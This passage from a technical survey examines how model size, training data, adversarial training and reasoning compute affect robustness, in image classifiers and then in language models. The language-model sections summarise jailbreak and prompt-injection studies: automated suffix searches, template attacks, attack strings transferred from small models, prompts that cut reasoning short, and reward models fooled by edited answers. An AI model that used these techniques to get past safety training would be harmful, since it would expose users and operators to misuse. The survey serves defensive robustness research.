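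The models that depart from the formula are more useful than its slopes. DINOv2-G, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained without labels on 142 million carefully selected images, had an attack success rate of 10.3 per cent, when the formula predicted about 20. SwinV2-L had a rate of 16.8 per cent, against a prediction of near 30. These gaps are as large as the effect of a tenfold change in parameters. Two SigLIP models, trained on about 155 times as many images as DINOv2-G, only came close to matching it, and most CLIP models, trained on captioned web pictures, did worse than their data volume would suggest. Image quality, which shifted the best split of compute on CIFAR-10, matters at least as much here.

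### Networks with a proof of robustness

A certificate proves that no alteration within a given radius changes the answer, whereas AutoAttack can only show that an attack failed. One way to get such a proof is to limit the Lipschitz constant from the law of robustness, now written K. Here an alteration's size is its l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The proof takes one line. If an alteration has length ε, the list of class scores moves by at most Kε, and the gap between any two scores shrinks by at most √2·Kε, which happens when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. The prediction is therefore safe if the top score f_j beats every other score f_i by enough:

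f_j(x) − f_i(x) > √2·K·ε.

With K = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the guarantee covers every alteration of length up to 0.35. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a guarantee at the chosen radius. The usual radius for CIFAR-10, 36/255, is small. An l-infinity attacker who changes every colour value by 8/255 makes an alteration of length 1.74, 12 times that radius.

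Training such a network requires no attack, since the guarantee can be part of the loss. This avoids the ninefold increase in compute from adversarial training, but it requires work to keep K under control.

### Why extra parameters stopped helping

The law of robustness suggests that smooth networks should be large, but for years making certified networks larger helped little. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that benefited less from added size beyond about a dozen blocks and 512 channels. At that size the network still could not fit the CIFAR-10 training set completely, so the problem was underfitting.

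Their explanation is that errors multiply, because the bound on K for the whole network is the product of the bounds for its layers. If each layer's bound is 5 per cent too high, the product is 1.8 times too high after 12 layers and 4.8 times too high after 32. Training then has to make the network much smoother than the guarantee requires, which uses up the capacity that the extra layers were meant to add.

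Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss because they preserve the length of every vector, so a layer's constant is exactly 1. Hu and colleagues added eight large orthogonal layers to the end of the network and trained it with higher-quality generated images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 rose from 70.0 to 78.1 per cent. But the usual methods keep an unconstrained matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one at every step, which takes a lot of compute in a large network.

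### LipNeXt at a billion parameters

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) removed the conversion. They update each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. Computing the rotation exactly requires a matrix exponential, but large networks train with small steps, so the first few terms of the exponential's series are enough. Once per epoch, the method replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors. LipNeXt also uses plain shifts instead of convolutions, because Hu's team proved that a convolution acting on a single channel preserves length only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign.

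They then tested two ways of enlarging the network, using 400 of the ImageNet classes and a radius of 1. The number of parameters doubles with each row in both columns.

| Parameters | Certified accuracy, wider (32 blocks) | Certified accuracy, deeper (width 2,048) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 22.9% | 22.4% |
| 128 million | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| 256 million | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 28.2% | 26.9% |
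| 1 billion | 30.0% | 26.8% |

Each doubling by width added 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth stopped helping at about 64 blocks, but that result is doubtful because the network with 128 blocks and a width of 2,048 has two reported certified accuracies. It scores 26.8 per cent in the depth comparison and 28.9 per cent in a comparison of different shapes at a billion parameters. That 2.1-point gap is larger than the 1.4-point range across all the shapes, from 28.6 to 30.0 per cent.

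On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, enlarging LipNeXt from one billion to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 21.1 to 22.4 per cent at radius 1 and from 40.3 to 41.2 per cent at radius 36/255. It also doubled the time per epoch, from 8.9 to 17.8 minutes. LipNeXt removed an obstacle to making certified networks larger, but whether size is the best use of the compute is still open. The scaling tests varied only width and depth, and included no run that trained the one-billion-parameter model for twice as long.

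Adding training images may well be a strong alternative to enlarging the model. BRONet, an earlier certified network with 86 million parameters, reached 37.6 per cent on ImageNet at 36/255 without generated images and 40.7 per cent with them. The latter is slightly higher than LipNeXt's result with a billion parameters and no generated images. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to training time for these networks. An epoch of the billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 15 per cent less time than an epoch of BRONet, mainly because only LipNeXt can use low-precision arithmetic.

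On CIFAR-10, the best size depended on how much robustness was wanted:

| Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

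Without generated images, the larger network had higher clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy at the smallest radius, but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to robust overfitting. When they added generated images, the larger network was more accurate at every radius. A developer with only the original 50,000 images would therefore choose a larger network for clean accuracy than for certified accuracy at 108/255, even with compute to spare.

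## 2024 to 2026: Size and adversarial training in language models

Most of the image classifiers in the earlier studies were trained on attacked examples throughout, but language models are usually trained on them only at the end. A developer first pretrains the model on a huge amount of ordinary text, then trains it briefly for a particular use, and adversarial training is at most a small part of that last stage. The choice is therefore between a large pretrained model with a little adversarial training and a smaller one with more of it. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) was the first large public study of robustness and size in this setting. It found that larger models needed fewer training examples to become robust, but more compute.

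### Classifiers built from pretrained models

Howe and colleagues used two families of pretrained models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia is a research family whose models all trained on the same 300 billion or so tokens, and the team used ten sizes. Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is more capable, but its developers published less about its training. To turn each model into a classifier, the team replaced its last layer, which normally scores every possible next token, with one that chooses between two classes. The Pythia classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 to 14 billion, but the team adversarially trained only those with up to 7 billion.

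Each classifier then learned one of six tasks from 20,000 examples:

- Spam: is this email spam?
- IMDB: is this film review positive?
- Helpful: which of two conversations has the more helpful assistant?
- Harmless: which of the two has the more harmless one?
- PasswordMatch: are these two passwords the same?
- WordLength: which of these two words is longer?

The attacker adds a short string of text to the input, usually at the end. The simplest attack uses random strings, and two stronger ones search automatically for a string that makes the model fail. Robustness is measured by the attack success rate, as in the earlier comparison of existing image models, and a lower rate means a more robust model.

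### Size without adversarial training

Before any adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On IMDB, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On Spam, the attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no clear difference. For the Qwen2.5 models, size helped somewhat on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam.

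Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 chat models, which answer questions instead of classifying texts, on harmful requests that the models normally refuse. In these models, robustness rose steadily with size. The team attributes this to the models' earlier safety training, from which larger models learn more per example.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) later compared chat models and found that attacks tended to succeed less often against larger ones (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12). With only seven models, a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance. The attacks succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time against a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 62.0 per cent of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion. Models from different developers differ in much more than size, so this evidence is weaker than the results within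 one family.

### Fewer rounds but more compute

Howe and colleagues run adversarial training in rounds. In each round, the strongest attack uses the current version of the model to search for harmful strings for 200 training texts, and the attacked texts go into a pool. The model then trains on 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest from the clean training set. Sampling from the pool favors recent texts and those that still cause a high loss. They also strengthen the attack during the run, from 8 search steps per text to 64, because the model becomes harder to fool.

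The search uses nearly all the compute. Each search step tries 128 candidate changes, so a round tests between about 200,000 and 1.6 million candidates. Training on 1,000 examples takes as much compute as 3,000 forward passes. Even if reusing earlier calculations cut the compute per candidate to a tenth of a full forward pass, the search would still take most of the total. By comparison, in the image recipe with ten PGD steps, the attack accounts for 21 of the 27 forward passes. Because the search runs the model, search compute grows in proportion to model size, as training compute does.

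Five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent for models of every size. Accuracy on clean texts usually held steady or improved. The runs didn't show the robust overfitting that Rice's team found on CIFAR-10, probably because they were so short. The longest run had 60 rounds, or 60,000 examples, equal to three passes through the training set. On CIFAR-10, overfitting began after about 90 passes.

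Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, but each round took so much more compute that smaller models were ahead at equal defence compute (the FLOPs for both the search and the training). This agrees with the CIFAR-10 test in which a smaller network trained for longer beat a larger one at equal compute. Part of the larger models' advantage per round also seems to come from starting out more robust. On tasks where they did, they kept their lead during adversarial training but did not extend it.

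### Four times the compute for ten times the size

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used the published data from these runs to measure how quickly the defence compute grows. Canale preregistered the method and decision rule before looking at the results. The reanalysis covers eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two runs of each on the Spam task. For each run, Canale found the defence compute at which attack success first fell to 10 per cent or less and stayed there at the next check. The test attack used 128 search steps, twice as many as the strongest attack in training.

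The compute needed grew as N^0.60, with a 95 per cent interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. For a model ten times as large, that gives

10^0.60 ≈ 4.0 times the defence compute,

or between 2.6 and 6.0 times over the whole interval. The number of training examples fell as N^(−0.42), so the larger model needs only 38 per cent as many. Since each example takes about ten times the compute, the total should come to 3.8 times as much, which is close to the direct estimate.

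Pretraining compute grows faster than this. Every Pythia model trained on the same number of tokens, so a model ten times as large took ten times the pretraining compute, and the share needed for defence falls to 4.0/10, or 40 per cent of what it was. The estimate C ≈ 6ND and the shares that Canale reports give these approximate totals:

| | Smallest model | Largest model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
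| Parameters | 7.6 million | 2.6 billion | 340× |
| Pretraining FLOPs | 1.4 × 10^19 | 4.7 × 10^21 | 340× |
| Defence compute as a share of pretraining | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.1× |
| Defence FLOPs | 4 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 33× |

Canale concludes that scaling helps, while Howe and colleagues, describing the same runs, call larger models less compute-efficient. Canale's conclusion is the useful one for a laboratory that sets aside a fixed percentage of its pretraining budget for defence. A developer with a fixed number of FLOPs for adversarial training should go by the absolute figures, which favour the smaller model.

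The exponent was lower on the three other tasks in the reanalysis:

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Defence compute for ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0× |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1× |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5× |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2× |

All four exponents lie between 0 and 1, so on every task a larger model needed more defence compute in total, but less relative to its pretraining compute.

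The main weakness is that the training recipe changed with model size. To keep compute roughly similar across models, Howe and colleagues planned 60 rounds for the smallest models and only 5 for the largest. The attack always rose from 8 to 64 search steps over the planned rounds, so in the second round a small model trained against attacks of about 10 steps and a large one against attacks of about 30. Small models may have used much of their compute on attacks too weak to make them much more robust. With a better recipe they might have reached the target sooner, and the true exponent would then be higher than 0.60. The four smallest models shared one recipe, but fitting them alone gives an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

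The attack used in training mattered more than model size. Random strings are a weak attack that takes little compute, but at every size and training length in these runs, models trained on them failed to get the stronger attack's success rate below 10 per cent. The lowest rates were between 15 and 35 per cent.

A model must be large enough to classify clean texts accurately. Canale excluded the smallest model from IMDB and WordLength because it was less than 90 per cent accurate on clean texts. On IMDB, accuracy rose from 86.1 per cent for the smallest Pythia model to 95.5 per cent for the largest, while on Spam it rose only from 98.0 to 99.0 per cent. A developer with a fixed defence budget and one known attack to resist would do best with the smallest pretrained model that is accurate enough on clean texts, which could be very small for a task like Spam.

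### Pretraining is already paid for

This problem differs from the one Bartoldson's team solved for images. Their budget was 7822ND, so choosing a network size also fixed the number of training images. In the Pythia experiments, every model is pretrained on the same number of tokens, and defence takes well under 1 per cent of the total compute. Someone who downloads a finished model needs to supply only the defence compute, because the pretraining is already done.

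If the compute budget also covers pretraining, a large model should be compared with a small one trained on enough extra text to use the same total compute. The 2.6-billion-parameter model took 340 times the pretraining compute of the smallest one, which makes the 33-fold difference in defence compute almost irrelevant. Counting pretraining makes the smaller model look even better, but that model was pretrained on only 300 billion tokens, and a developer with the larger model's budget could train it on more.

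The Pythia models cannot be used for that comparison because the larger ones also had more pretraining compute and far fewer tokens per parameter, and all three differences could affect robustness. The largest model trained on about 25 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's 20, and the smallest on more than 20,000.

No published experiment appears to fix pretraining compute, vary model size against training tokens and measure adversarial robustness. Researchers could pretrain a model of 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and one of 3 billion on 100 billion tokens, which would take about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOPs each. They would then give both models the same defence compute and attack them in the same way. This gap in the research matters because developers routinely train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest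 Qwen2.5 model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, or about 36,000 per parameter, and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion.

Two observations hint at the effect of extra pretraining. First, robustness differed less between sizes in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge pretraining dataset, much of it written by larger models, is part of the reason. Its narrower range of sizes also explains some of the difference. Second, *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) compares many existing small models and finds almost no correlation between size and average attack success rate (+0.11). Simple attacks succeeded less often on models with more training tokens, with correlations of −0.49 and −0.52 for two of these attacks. Larger models were easier to fool with two attacks that were more sophisticated and used meaningful text, perhaps because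 they understood the attacker's instructions better.

These correlations favour longer training over size, but they come from models that differ in data, developer and safety training. Newer models also tend to be trained on more tokens and to have better safety training, which could produce the same pattern. The study recommends choosing the training data carefully over increasing model size or the number of training tokens.

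### What it costs to attack

So far the attacker has had a fixed number of search steps. That favours small models, because each step against them takes less compute but counts the same. If the attacker has a fixed amount of compute instead, larger models gain an advantage.

Under Canale's exponent, a model ten times as large needs about four times the defence compute to hold attack success at 10 per cent against 128 search steps. The attacker needs ten times the compute for those steps, since each one runs the larger model, so the ratio of the attacker's compute to the defender's rises by a factor of about 2.5. This comparison leaves out ordinary use, where the defender also needs ten times the compute for every query.

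Howe and colleagues measured the compute an attacker needs to succeed 2 per cent of the time after different amounts of adversarial training. At every model size they studied, doubling the defence compute less than doubled the compute needed for the attack, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. For example, suppose the compute needed for the attack grew as the square root of the defence compute. An attacker who started with just enough compute would then have twice as much as necessary if both sides quadrupled theirs.

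Increasing model size shifted the whole curve of attack compute against defence compute in the defender's favour. If that continues at larger sizes, attacking could eventually take more compute than defending, although this extrapolates from classifiers on a few tasks. The comparison is also between the compute for adversarial training, which is done once and protects the model against everyone, and the compute for attacking a single text.

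Larger models were also more robust to one change in the attack. During training, the harmful string always came at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues moved it to 90 per cent of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on Spam, while small ones gained robustness more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, training did not reliably protect models of any size. A small model may therefore be the best use of defence compute against a known attack but a poor choice against an attacker who varies the method.

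Whether larger models take more compute to attack depends on the kind of attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the compute, in trillions of FLOPs, needed to get harmful answers from chat models half of the time. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 with a compute-heavy automated search and with a method that uses little compute and wraps the request in ready-made templates.

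| Parameters | Compute, search | Compute, templates | Success in ten attempts, search | Success in ten attempts, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 13.4 | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |

The largest model was about 15 times the size of the smallest. The search took 20 times as much compute against it, and the templates only 2.8 times as much. Much of the 20-fold rise reflects the compute needed to run a larger model, since the same number of search steps would have taken about 15 times as much. The fall in attack success from 99 to 73 per cent is better evidence that the larger model resisted the search more strongly.

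The figure for templates is also hard to interpret, because Ehghaghi and colleagues include in the attacker's compute a separate model that judges each answer and stays the same size whatever the target. This probably explains why the total compute grew so much less than the target's size. The success rates are easier to interpret, and they leave little doubt that size gave almost no protection against the low-compute attack.

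Training a model of fixed size further after pretraining had a larger effect than increasing model size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, a family of openly documented models, after each stage of training. Training on example answers raised the compute needed for a successful template attack from 9.2 to 52.4 trillion FLOPs. This 5.7-fold increase was twice the increase from using a model 15 times as large. Two further stages, one based on preferences between answers and one on automatically checked rewards, lowered the compute needed to 40.9 and then 25.7 trillion FLOPs. Longer training can therefore reduce robustness if it is not designed to improve it.

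Safety training does not always protect a model against attack. A version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters was trained with reinforcement learning on attacks written in ordinary language. Within ten attempts, templates succeeded against it 83 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the standard version. The automated search, which produces strings unlike ordinary language, succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the standard version. The team did not adapt its attacks to particular defences, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than these figures suggest.

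An attacker can also avoid some of the compute that a large target requires by searching on a small model and reusing the results. Strings that the search found on the 0.5-billion-parameter model worked 15 per cent of the time against a newer Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. Most of the compute for such an attack goes into running the small model, so the target's size hardly affects the total.

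### Reward models

A reward model scores answers so that a chat model can learn to produce better ones. If the reward model is easy to fool, the chat model can learn to exploit its errors instead of improving. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2. Most attacks edited a bad answer step by step, up to 512 times, until it scored higher than a good one. The attack in the last column inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises.

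| Parameters | Changes to letters and words | Gradient-guided changes | Natural-looking word changes | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The model with 3 billion parameters was the most robust against all three kinds of editing, and inserted sentences fooled the largest model most often. All three models were trained on the same 26 million pairs of answers, so this stage took more than twice as much compute for the 8-billion-parameter model as for the 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model was still less robust. As far as Tamber and colleagues know, none of the three had adversarial training. There was only one model of each size, so the 3-billion-parameter model's lead could also be due to chance in training.

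The paper's results also allow a rough comparison between adversarial training and training on more data at a fixed size. Tamber and colleagues trained their own 3-billion-parameter reward model from the same Llama model as Skywork's, but on far fewer pairs. Without adversarial training, changes to letters and words fooled it 93.3 per cent of the time. Adversarial training with several kinds of attack lowered this to 62.7 per cent, while Skywork's model, with ordinary training on many more pairs, was fooled 57.3 per cent of the time. Adversarial training barely changed the smaller-data model's average accuracy on clean benchmarks, which went from 63.3 to 62.9 per cent.

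| Reward model with 3 billion parameters | Changes to letters and words | Gradient-guided changes | Natural-looking word changes | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer pairs, ordinary training | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Fewer pairs, adversarial training | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |
| 26 million pairs, ordinary training | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |

Training for much longer on new data thus protected against editing about as well as adversarial training did, while increasing the size from 3 to 8 billion parameters did not help. This fits the image results, in which adding new examples often helped more than enlarging the network. The comparison is rough, though, because the runs differed in training recipe, data quality and compute.

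### Reasoning as another use of compute

A developer can also spend compute after training, each time the model answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and more steps take more compute. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this improves robustness in o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models, without adversarial training against the attacks in the study. They tried this because extra pretraining had done little for robustness, and they cite earlier work in which resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) fell as pretraining compute rose.

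In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. In another, it had to use a web page containing planted instructions to answer a question. With enough reasoning, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero in most cases. Some attacks failed when the model did very little reasoning because it could not follow the attacker's pattern, so their success rate first rose with more reasoning and then fell.

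Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. Zaremba and colleagues then tested the successful prompts from each level on the other four.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
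| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level required about twice as many attempts as the lowest. Prompts from other levels worked about half as often, but nearly all of that improvement had appeared by the third level. With only 80 such prompts per level, the success rates at the top three levels are too close to tell apart.

More reasoning did not help when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker could often rephrase a harmful request so that answering it was not clearly a violation, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Attackers can also try to make a model reason less. One such prompt worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A developer could watch for unusually short reasoning as a possible sign of this attack.

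*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that more reasoning also made several smaller open models more robust, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden. If attackers had access to the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for instance through adversarial training. If so, reasoning is unlikely to replace adversarial training, and each could make the other more worthwhile.

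Adversarial training uses compute once, while reasoning uses it on every query, at about 2N FLOPs per token. For the largest model in Canale's reanalysis, the defence compute of 1.4 × 10^18 FLOPs would be enough to generate roughly 270 million tokens. At 1,000 extra reasoning tokens per query, a model of that size would use the same amount after about 270,000 queries. A popular service could pass that number within hours, but a model with few users might never reach it.

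Model size also trades off against reasoning length, because a model one tenth the size can generate ten times as many tokens for the same compute. Zaremba and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning within each model but did not compare models of different sizes at equal compute per answer. Their results do not show whether a small model that reasons at length would resist attacks better than a large one that answers quickly.
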